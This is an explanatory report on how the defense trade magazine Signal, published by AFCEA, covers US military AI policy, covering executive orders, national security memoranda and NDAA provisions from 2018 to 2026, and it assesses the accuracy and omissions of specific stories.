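# Signal magazine's coverage of US defense AI policy: executive orders, defense acts and national strategy

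## Signal, its publisher and the policies it reports on

Signal is a monthly magazine and news site about military communications, information technology and intelligence. Its publisher, AFCEA International, is a US association for people from the military, government, industry and academia who work in those fields. AFCEA brands the magazine and its website SIGNAL Media; neither is connected to the Signal messaging app. The magazine has long covered artificial intelligence (AI). An index page on AFCEA's site lists an article from about 2000 on pattern-recognizing software agents that sift data. Since 2018, when the Pentagon opened its first central AI office, the subject has also included presidential orders, defense laws and departmental strategies.

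Many of Signal's readers work for the agencies that these documents direct, or for companies that sell to those agencies. The publisher, AFCEA, has a stake in both groups. To judge an article, a reader needs to know something about AFCEA and about what an executive order or a defense act can and cannot do.

### AFCEA and its magazine

AFCEA began in May 1946 as the Army Signal Association. By its own account, its founders included Maj. Gen. Harry Ingles, David Sarnoff of the radio company RCA and the film producer Darryl Zanuck. They wanted to maintain in peacetime the ties between the armed forces and industry that had helped them during the war. The association became the Armed Forces Communications Association in 1947, added "Electronics" to its name in 1954 and shortened the name to AFCEA International in 2018. Signal also dates from 1946 and initially covered the Army Signal Corps, the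 branch that runs the Army's communications, according to AFCEA's *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission* (2026).

AFCEA is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and trade associations, not charities. AFCEA (2026) counts more than 30,000 individual members, more than 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters in over 30 countries. The individuals range from enlisted personnel and junior officials to generals and company executives. Firms join to sell, and AFCEA recruits them by offering "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers" and telling them they can "win business through the contacts you make". Some also pay to sponsor events or parts of the magazine. The consulting firm KPMG (2026) was a Platinum Sponsor of AFCEA's West conference in San Diego. SAIC, a large defense contractor, sponsors Signal's cyber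 section, whose title appears above the label "Brought to you by SAIC" on SIGNAL Media's *Disruptive By Design* page.

AFCEA members receive Signal at no extra cost. Others pay $50 a year for the digital edition or $80 for print, at the 2025 rates in AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media*. Combined print and digital circulation averaged 33,500 in fiscal year 2025, according to AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), a guide and price list for advertisers. An older media kit from SIGNAL Media lists 28,062. Most copies presumably go to members as part of their dues, so circulation is a weak guide to how many people choose to read the magazine.

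AFCEA's published figures on those readers come from a 2020 survey of members and subscribers. In that survey, 91% of readers held a bachelor's degree and 60% an advanced one, and nearly two-thirds had some part in buying decisions. Half of the active-duty military readers were officers. SIGNAL Media's current advertising page omits that this last figure covers only active-duty military readers, which makes it look as if half of the whole audience are serving officers.

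Advertisers matter more to the magazine's finances than readers might expect from its subscription prices. A full-page advertisement costs $9,800, as much as 196 one-year digital subscriptions. Companies can also buy articles. For $16,500, SIGNAL Media offers a two-page feature on a topic the company chooses, based on a professional magazine writer's interviews with the company's experts. For $6,825, a Signal journalist records a video interview with a company's executives, and Signal publishes a summary article on its website. A company can also place 400 to 600 words of its own text online for $1,900. Signal's website therefore carries both news and paid text, and the magazine's journalists work on at least the video interviews. Readers who arrive from a search engine should check whether an article is news or paid text.

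### The conferences and the disclosure line

AFCEA's conferences bring officials and contractors together. Government and military attendees register for free, and companies pay for exhibition space and sponsorship. AFCEA counted 10,449 participants at West 2025, 44% of them from the military and government. TechNet Cyber, held in Baltimore, drew 4,151, with 22% from the military and government. Companies come in large part to meet the officials, and AFCEA lists "access to senior decision-makers and influencers" among the opportunities its events give members.

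The Pentagon regularly uses these meetings to communicate with industry. In February 2026, its chief information officer's staff announced in *Cyber Workforce Summit Unites Military, Government, and Industry Leaders to Advance Readiness* (2026) that they would meet industry and academic leaders at an AFCEA summit on the grounds of the National Defense University. For TechNet Cyber that year, companies submitted products in response to three problem statements from government representatives, according to AFCEA's *TNCyber 2026 Innovation Showcase* (2026).

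Signal's reporters cover the talks. SIGNAL Media's *2024 Intelligence & National Security Summit Coverage* (2024) gathers eight articles on one August 2024 event on a single page, above an invitation to join AFCEA. SIGNAL Media also sells sponsorship of its event coverage. It charges $6,825 for sole sponsorship of the daily recap emails at one event, including a banner on the event coverage page and 120 words of the sponsor's own "thought leadership". Adding a video interview of the sponsor's executives brings the price to $10,000 per event, or $45,000 for five events.

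Signal discloses its tie to AFCEA at the end of articles on AFCEA events. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* covers a panel at a 2026 summit, where Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke alongside a general from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the head of an AI company. The article ends by naming the summit's two hosts, AFCEA and the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, and stating that "SIGNAL Media is the official media of AFCEA International." The same sentence closes AFCEA's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a February 2026 symposium where an AFCEA vice president asked the questions on stage. The disclosure is accurate and easy to find, but it does not show that companies pay to be near the speakers or which companies sponsored the event.

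The arrangement has advantages for readers. SIGNAL Media's *About SIGNAL* says the magazine's staff often have "access to news faster" than other defense publications, which is plausible. In June 2026 a Signal journalist recorded a podcast with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, during TechNet Cyber. Officials at these events speak on the record to people who build and buy the systems under discussion, often in more detail than a general newspaper would print. An audience of specialists is also likely to notice a technical mistake.

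The same arrangement gives Signal a reason not to offend officials. AFCEA needs them to keep accepting its invitations because it offers exhibitors and sponsors their presence, and Signal would put that business at risk if it embarrassed a speaker. The staff, according to the same page, "care deeply about AFCEA and believe in its mission". AFCEA's business interest could affect which questions reporters ask and whom they call afterwards, even if nobody ordered them to go easy.

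This argument about incentives does not prove that Signal has softened any particular story. The magazine promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting", and its articles do include unwelcome remarks. Signal printed Stanley's comment to the 2026 summit that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go". The February report, in the reporter's own words, describes the military's use of AI as "rocky of late", though it does not explain why. Printing an official's candid remarks about the department carries little risk, however, because the official has already chosen to make them. If the publisher's interest affects coverage, it is more likely to do so through omission, such as leaving out critics who were not on the program or not asking an awkward follow-up question. A reader can look for such gaps by comparing the articles with the official texts and accounts from outside AFCEA.

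### Three kinds of report

How much the publisher's interest matters depends partly on where an article gets its material. Signal's coverage of AI policy comes mainly in three forms:

- A news story on a new document can show what the government announced and how the first commentators took it, but not what agencies later did about it.
- A report on legislation can show what a bill or act required at the time of writing; it cannot show that the wording survived until the president signed it, or that the Pentagon complied.
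- A conference report mainly relays what speakers said at an event. It is good evidence of what an official said in public, and weak evidence that the official was right.

The disclosure line appears in the conference reports but not in *New AI Regulation To Create New Standards for Developers*, a 2023 SIGNAL Media news story on a presidential order, although the publisher is the same. The story drew on a White House release and comments from two outside experts, so AFCEA's events had less influence on it, and the greater risk was dependence on the government's own summary.

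SIGNAL Media's *Digital Editions* page states that the monthly issues and the digital archive, which begins in October 2012, are for members and subscribers only, so this report considers only Signal articles that anyone can read on the web. Not finding an article about a particular document is therefore no evidence that Signal never published one.

### Four kinds of policy instrument

The policy documents Signal covers differ in legal force, and headlines tend to obscure the difference. The 2023 story, for example, calls an executive order a "regulation".

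An executive order comes from the president alone. It directs executive branch officials to do something or stop doing it, carries a number and appears in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, according to the notes on one such order in Ballotpedia's *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence*. The order binds agencies, and it affects companies when an agency uses powers that Congress has already granted, for instance to demand information or change the terms of a contract. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told SIGNAL Media in 2023 that the new order was "more like a work plan than a rule" and that Congress would have to act on matters such as privacy.

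A later president can end an executive order with a signature, courts can block it, and Congress can legislate against it. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Revocation does not by itself undo what agencies did under the old order, so Trump's next AI order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's.

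A national security memorandum is also a presidential directive, but the president addresses it to the officials who handle defense, intelligence and foreign affairs. Biden called his National Security Memoranda (NSM), and Trump calls his National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPM). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists fifteen addressees, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director, and sets many of them deadlines of 90 or 120 days. It also calls for a classified annex, so reporters may see only part of the policy. Under a closing clause, private parties gain no rights they could enforce in court. Like executive orders, these memoranda affect companies indirectly, mostly through their contracts.

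One president's memorandum can also cancel another's. A single sentence in NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). Biden had addressed NSM-25 to much the same departments on October 24, 2024. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promotes the replacement and calls the older document "outdated". Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so NSM-25 had lasted a little over nineteen months.

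The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is a law that Congress passes each year to set defense policy and authorize spending, though separate appropriations acts provide the money. It binds the Pentagon whoever is president, and its provisions last until they expire or Congress amends or repeals them. It often affects contractors indirectly. *CMMC for AI?*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that one AI section of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write new procurement rules, which will then apply to companies, but sets no deadline for putting the requirements into effect. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a briefing from the law firm Freshfields, accordingly told companies in January 2026 that strict requirements were "on the way". An article that reports the passage of an NDAA may therefore describe duties that no contractor has yet.

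A department strategy has the narrowest reach. The Pentagon's leaders issue it to the military services, agencies and commands under them, and it has to fit within the law and the president's directives. It gives outsiders no rights or direct duties, though contractors can use it to judge where money is likely to go. Strategies often end without any formal act, when new leaders publish their own and staff work from that instead.

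The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a policy agenda with nearly a hundred federal actions, and the plan fits none of these types. It makes recommendations to agencies, and three executive orders issued alongside it contain the binding instructions. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* covers those orders.

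The table below lists the main instruments since 2018 by date of signature or release. Official publication can come slightly later. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) appeared two days after Biden signed the order, and Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) appeared three days after Trump signed his. The latest entry is The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Congress also passed a defense act for every fiscal year between the two in the table.

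| Date | Instrument | Issuer |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2018 | NDAA for fiscal year 2019 | Congress |
| February 11, 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | President Trump |
| February 12, 2019 | Public summary of the 2018 AI strategy | Pentagon |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden |
| November 2, 2023 | Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy | Pentagon |
| October 24, 2024 | NSM-25 | President Biden |
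| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | President Trump |
| July 23, 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | White House |
| December 18, 2025 | NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | Congress |
| January 2026 | AI strategy for the Department of War | Pentagon |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | President Trump |
| June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 | President Trump |
| September 29, 2026 | Executive order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" | President Trump |

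## News stories on presidential orders, memoranda and plans

Signal's 2023 story "New AI Regulation To Create New Standards for Developers" is an example of how the magazine covers a new presidential document at short notice. The story cites a White House release "on Monday", the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so it probably appeared within days. The official text of the order fills more than 35 pages, so a story of about 400 words had to leave most of it out.

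### Defense AI and NIST standards

SIGNAL Media opened the story by saying that AI innovation in defense "will need to adhere to" standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that publishes technical standards and guidance. This was the most important sentence in the story for people who build or buy military systems, but it was wrong for most of the systems they would have had in mind.

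In section 4.1 of the order, Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines and best practices for developing AI safely, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". Such guidelines are voluntary for developers. NIST also had to write guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The text published by the Federal Register exempts from the red-teaming guidelines any AI "used as a component of a national security system", the legal category for government computer systems used for military or intelligence work.

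Section 10, on the government's own use of AI, makes the same exception. Biden told the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises how agencies run, to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing partly on an existing NIST framework. Agencies would have to follow them except for AI in national security systems. Signal's claim is therefore nearly true for payroll software at the Pentagon but false for a system that picks targets or analyzes intelligence. A year later, MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* confirmed that the White House's AI guidance had until then covered only systems outside national security.

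Near the end of its story, Signal correctly reported that the White House would issue a separate memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4.8 of the order gave two presidential advisers 270 days to submit a draft, which had to cover the national security systems that Biden had exempted elsewhere. This plan should have prompted Signal to correct its opening sentence, but the story did not connect the two and so did not tell readers that the main rules for defense AI were still to come.

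### The duty to report

Signal quoted the White House release on the order's strictest provision. Companies developing "any foundation model that poses a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health would have to notify the government when training the model and share "the results of all red-team safety tests". A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses.

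Biden made this duty binding by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president compel or encourage companies to act in the interest of national security. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, judged in *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) that he had most likely relied on the part of the act that lets the government demand information. The commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring companies to report their training plans, their security measures, their red-team test results and who held the model's weights, the numbers that help determine its outputs.

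Signal left out the computing thresholds for reporting. Until the commerce secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines sat in one data center, shared a very fast network and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the general threshold for models.

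In the interim, officials needed only a count of operations, which a company can estimate before training begins. Readers of the release could easily think that officials would judge the danger of each model. A small defense contractor could have seen from the number of operations that the duty was meant for much larger companies.

The word "all" was also too broad, but this mistake came from the White House, whose release Signal quoted accurately. The order required the results of relevant tests based on NIST's guidance. Until NIST had written that guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporter could have found the difference by comparing the release with the order, but may have written the story before the full text was easy to obtain.

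### Two experts and a headline

The story's most useful comment comes from James Andrew Lewis, the think tank expert, who called the order "more like a work plan than a rule". That description fits poorly with the word "regulation" in the headline. In American law, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under powers from Congress, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. Most of Biden's order instead told agencies to write guidance, studies or proposals by a certain date, as a work plan would. Lewis's description fits the reporting duty less well, because companies above the threshold would have had to comply.

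The headline therefore describes one provision and misrepresents most of the others. Someone who read only the headline would have believed the opposite of what Signal's best source had said. Lewis still thought the order was a good plan with "real heft", because US industry largely supported it.

Signal's other expert, Lisa Plaggemier of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes online safety, called the order a "pivotal stride" and said that more regulation and global cooperation would have to follow. In the remarks Signal printed, she did not discuss any particular provision. The story quotes no Pentagon official, AI company or opponent of the order, so Lewis's remark about industry support went untested. Neither expert addressed the opening claim about defense.

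The order did give the Pentagon specific work, as the Congressional Research Service explained six weeks later. The defense secretary had 180 days to complete a pilot project that used AI to find and fix weaknesses in national security software. He also had to commission a study from the National Academies on AI and biological risks, and to report to the president on gaps in AI talent for national defense. Signal mentioned none of these tasks, though its reporter had far less time than the two analysts at the research service. Their note also cites the analyst Michael Klare, who thought poor red-team results might deter the Pentagon from buying a company's models. It wrongly dates the order to October 20, while the official text is dated October 30.

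Signal also wrote that the order "should be fully implemented within one year", but several of the order's deadlines were later than that. The National Science Foundation had 540 days to set up four new AI research institutes. President Trump revoked the order after 448 days. Signal's page doesn't mention the revocation, so a reader could think the order is still in force.

Lewis's forecast has held up better than the order. He thought Congress was unlikely to pass the needed laws, especially on privacy. Signal was more hopeful, describing a formal policy as working its way through Congress. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reported that Congress had still not passed a general AI law as of December 2025, although 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures that year. That account concerns general AI law, not privacy, which was Lewis's main example. Congress has legislated on military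 AI in the annual defense acts, which Lewis did not discuss in the story.

### The 2024 memorandum

Biden signed NSM-25, the memorandum Signal had told its readers to expect, ninety days after the draft was due. Its text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, opens by stating that it fulfills section 4.8 of the 2023 order. DLA Piper's *White House issues "first-ever" National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) explained to the law firm's clients that Biden had told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly, but safely and responsibly. The agencies also had to protect privacy and civil rights, and a companion framework set out how to manage the risks, according to Biometric Update's *White House issues policy directive on defense, intelligence use of AI*.

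The memorandum did give NIST a role in this field by making its AI Safety Institute industry's main point of contact in the government, MeriTalk reported. That role still falls well short of the binding standards in Signal's 2023 opening.

Searches turned up no freely available Signal story on NSM-25, but other trade publications covered it for similar readers. DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, quoted Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, describing the new framework as "a demand signal to industry". He meant that the government could now tell companies what it wanted across all the national security agencies. Previously, individual officials in the services had made piecemeal arrangements.

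### The AI Action Plan

Trump's first AI order of his second term, Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, led to the AI Action Plan. He gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan, and they released a 23-page document on July 23, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The advisers were Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, the AI and crypto adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

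DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reports that the plan called for the Pentagon to "aggressively adopt" AI and create a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems. Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommended actions in the plan that named the Defense Department.

Several accounts made these recommendations sound like orders. MeriTalk wrote that the plan was "tasking" the Pentagon with using AI to transform its operations, and *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), from the law firm Akin Gump, counted more than 100 "policy directives". Signal had made a similar error in 2023 by using the word "regulation". Breaking Defense avoided the error by noting in parentheses that the plan was not an executive order and only recommended actions.

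Searches found only one freely available reference to the plan in Signal, and it is brief. AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security* reports on an April 2026 symposium of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, where Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's central AI office, welcomed the plan and also mentioned the department's January 2026 AI strategy. He told the audience not to assume that whatever had blocked a project a year or two earlier was still an obstacle. The article does not explain what the plan recommended, and it quotes nobody outside the office on whether the obstacles had gone.

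### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after refusing an earlier version in May. He had canceled a signing event to avoid anything that might reduce the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The order concerns the ability of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to find and exploit software flaws.

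The central part of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) would make the determination. In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Participating companies could let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

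The length of the access period had been one of the main points of dispute. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump also included a clause stating that this part of the order did not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

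SIGNAL Media's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting* covers a speech that Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton delivered at TechNet Cyber on the day Trump signed an order on the security risks of frontier models. The article discusses the order in two sentences. The first reports the signing, and the second describes the 60-day deadline, the classified evaluation and the term "covered frontier models".

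Both sentences are accurate, though the reporter was covering another subject and dealt with this one quickly. They omit what happens to a model once it counts as covered. Because they also leave out the voluntary access and the clause against licensing, a reader might well think the government had given itself the power to delay a release. PBS, writing for a general audience, made clear that the review was voluntary.

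Companies that sell to the Pentagon had a particular reason to want this detail. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised clients of the law firm Skadden that developers who stayed out would face no penalty under the order but might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Although participation was voluntary, a defense supplier could therefore feel more pressure to take part than a company with no government business.

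Signal also omitted the order's direct instructions to the Pentagon. The secretary had 30 days to make the cyber defense of the department's information systems a priority. The Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and others, had the same 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. Stanton spoke that day about how quickly his organization could repair such flaws, so the clearinghouse would have fit Signal's article better than the evaluation process did.

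### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's national security memorandum, NSPM-11, followed three days later. The Office of the Federal Register (2026) dates it June 5 in the official record, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives June 6, evidently by mistake. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes Biden's companion framework on managing risks.

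Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. According to the text released by the White House, he also ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and asked that it match the rules for civilian systems as far as appropriate. This moved military AI somewhat closer to what Signal had prematurely described in 2023.

Other clauses gave contractors more reason to worry. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Klare connects these clauses to a dispute in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use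 its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

Outside experts disagreed about the memorandum's direction. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service". Klare saw a more cautious administration, citing the memorandum's requirements for testing and its ban on unlawful surveillance. They disagreed partly because Klare compared the memorandum with Trump's earlier directives, which had fewer restraints, while the privacy group focused on the protections that agencies would lose. An article that quoted only one of them would have been one-sided.

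### The September 2026 Accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House presented the White House Accord, an industry agreement on safety controls for frontier models, and an executive order that adopts the term "super intelligence". *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) covered both for an audience of government contractors. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, published the same day by the trade publication Defense One, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Searches found no freely available Signal story on the Accord.

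The Pentagon has also adopted the new vocabulary. Its central AI office, the CDAO, is now called the Super Intelligence Office and has a new logo and web address, according to an announcement reprinted by Soldier Systems. Anyone looking for Signal's coverage of the office will need to search for both names.

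## Reports on the AI provisions of the annual defense acts

Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that the bill attracts AI measures because it is one of the few that Congress treats as "must-pass" every year.

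Searches for Signal's coverage of the 2019, 2021 and 2026 acts found one freely available story, AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity*, which has only three sentences about AI.

### Signal's story on the 2026 act

Signal published the story after President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025, so it could report the final provisions. The story begins with the $900.6 billion in funding that the act supports and the $15.1 billion that the Pentagon had requested for cyberspace, 4.1% more than the year before. It then covers policy, including higher pay for some cyber staff and a faster review of hardware and software that need an "authority to operate", the security approval a product must have before the military can use it on its systems. The story does not discuss what the faster review means for companies waiting for that approval.

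In its first sentence on AI, Signal says only that the bill "also focuses on" AI and machine learning. In the second, it quotes a claim that the act "speeds up development and improves access to AI models" by creating a cross-functional team, a group drawn from different parts of the Pentagon. In the third, it mentions an AI Futures Steering Committee. Signal gives no section numbers or deadlines for these provisions.

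The only commentary in the story comes from a report by the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the act. Signal does not date the report or link it to a stage of the bill, so a reader cannot tell whether the quotations describe a draft or the law. The committee published at least one summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, long before the final text existed. It describes the draft that members approved by 26 votes to 1 in July 2025.

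MeriTalk reported that the final text of the defense act left out a proposal to override state AI laws, although Trump and leading Republicans in Congress had supported it.

Signal also seems to have miscopied one quotation, in which the defense secretary must study the "optical use" of military operations to deter attacks. The intended word is almost certainly "optimal".

### The acts for 2019 to 2025

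Congress laid the foundations in Section 238 of the act for fiscal year 2019, which required the defense secretary to write a strategic plan for AI and coordinate the department's work on it, as CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018) explained. The secretary had to put a senior official in charge. According to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), that official's tasks included guidance on classifying AI work, help with ethical and legal policies, and a study of the technology within a year.

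Section 238 also defines AI in five alternative ways. One covers any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that can learn from experience. Another covers techniques, such as machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task. A system has to fit only one alternative, so the definition covers much older and simpler software than today's language models.

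In Section 1051 of the same act, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary, independent body, to consider how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defense needs. An organizational document from the commission, NSCAI (2020), gives October 2020 as the due date for its final report. The commission published *The Final Report* in March 2021.

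Two members of the House Armed Services Committee added nearly a dozen of the AI commission's recommendations to their committee's version of the 2022 act, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. The amendments were not yet law when the article appeared.

SIGNAL's *March 2019* (2019), published seven months after the 2019 act, includes a section on AI. The section's six titles concern research and social effects, such as attacks on machine learning and fake fingerprints generated by software. None of the titles mentions the act, though the articles may discuss it.

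The 2021 act became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. Some of its provisions reached well beyond defense. Crowell & Moring's *Advancing America's Dominance in AI* (2021) points the firm's clients to Sections 5101 to 5106, which set up a national AI initiative, and to Section 5201, which funds AI research institutes. The act also defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Biden used this definition in his 2023 order.

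Section 808 was the more immediate change for defense contractors. It required the defense secretary to give the director of the JAIC, then the Pentagon's AI office, the buying powers of an agency head, according to the text in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*. Air Force Times' *5 questions on the future of the Pentagon's top AI office* (2020), published days before the bill became law, noted that the office would also gain a board of advisers and report to the deputy secretary. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) puts the bill's length at 4,517 pages.

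The next acts added narrower programs. In the 2024 act, Congress told the Pentagon to pay outsiders for finding flaws in foundation models (Section 1542) and to run a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated media (Section 1543). Section 221 of the 2025 act concerns how the Pentagon defines and plans its AI workforce, according to a section-by-section list from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reports that the text of that act also includes an AI Security Center at the NSA. Congress left out a bill to authorize a national pool of AI research resources.

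### What the 2026 act requires

Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, Public Law 119-60. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that Congress gave AI its own subtitle within the title on cyberspace but scattered other AI provisions through the act. Three provisions matter most for judging Signal's story.

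Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as tampering with training data and theft of model weights. Procurement rules will apply these requirements to contractors. The rules have no deadline, but Congress asked for a progress report by June 16, 2026. Because the section is in the cybersecurity subtitle, a reporter who checked only the AI subtitle would miss it. Signal's story focuses on cybersecurity but omits the section, which will probably cost the magazine's corporate readers more than any other AI provision in the act.

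Section 1533 creates the cross-functional team that Signal mentions in its second sentence about AI. The defense secretary had until June 1, 2026, to set up the team under the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office. The team must write a common framework for assessing AI models, including their performance and security, and the department must then assess its major AI systems. Companies may eventually have to supply test results or documents for these assessments, so vendors would want to know the timetable.

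Section 1535 creates the AI Futures Steering Committee. The table lists the main deadlines in the three sections as they stood on December 5, 2026.

| Section | Who must do what | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Defense secretary sets up the steering committee | April 1, 2026 | Passed |
| 1533 | Defense secretary sets up the assessment team | June 1, 2026 | Passed |
| 1513 | Pentagon reports to Congress on the security framework | June 16, 2026 | Passed |
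| 1535 | Steering committee reports to Congress | January 31, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Team completes its assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Pentagon assesses its major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

Searches found no Signal story that followed up on any of these deadlines, and the Pentagon may not have done the work even where a deadline has passed.

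### The steering committee, from statute to story

Congress requires the steering committee to develop policies for adopting AI, assess where the technology is heading, and analyze its risks and what adversaries are doing with it, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The committee's subjects include artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet every quarter.

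Signal's sentence on the committee reduces this to "AI trajectory and development analyses to develop adoption strategies at the Pentagon". The reporter kept the forecasting and the adoption but left out the risks and the adversaries. Nothing in the sentence is false, but it describes a committee whose only purpose is to help the Pentagon adopt AI. The quotation about the assessment team has a similar emphasis. It mentions oversight but presents the team as a way to speed up development.

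The sentence also omits who must act and by when. In about ten more words, Signal could have written that the defense secretary must set up the committee by April 1, 2026, to plan for advanced AI, study its risks and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Readers could then have checked in April whether the committee existed and asked who was on it, and would know to look for its report in early 2027.

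The section number would also have helped, because a reader could use it to find the statute in seconds instead of relying on the committee's summary or Signal's.

### Disagreement over the safeguards

Supporters of the 2026 act said it did more than speed up AI adoption. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised Congress for "mandating" AI's "responsible use across America's defense infrastructure". *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, contrasted the act with Trump's AI Action Plan, calling it "not all gas, no brakes" because Congress had ordered processes for identifying, measuring and reducing AI risks.

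Toh's *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025) gave the 2026 defense bill a mixed review three days before Trump signed it. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" on military AI in the next defense act.

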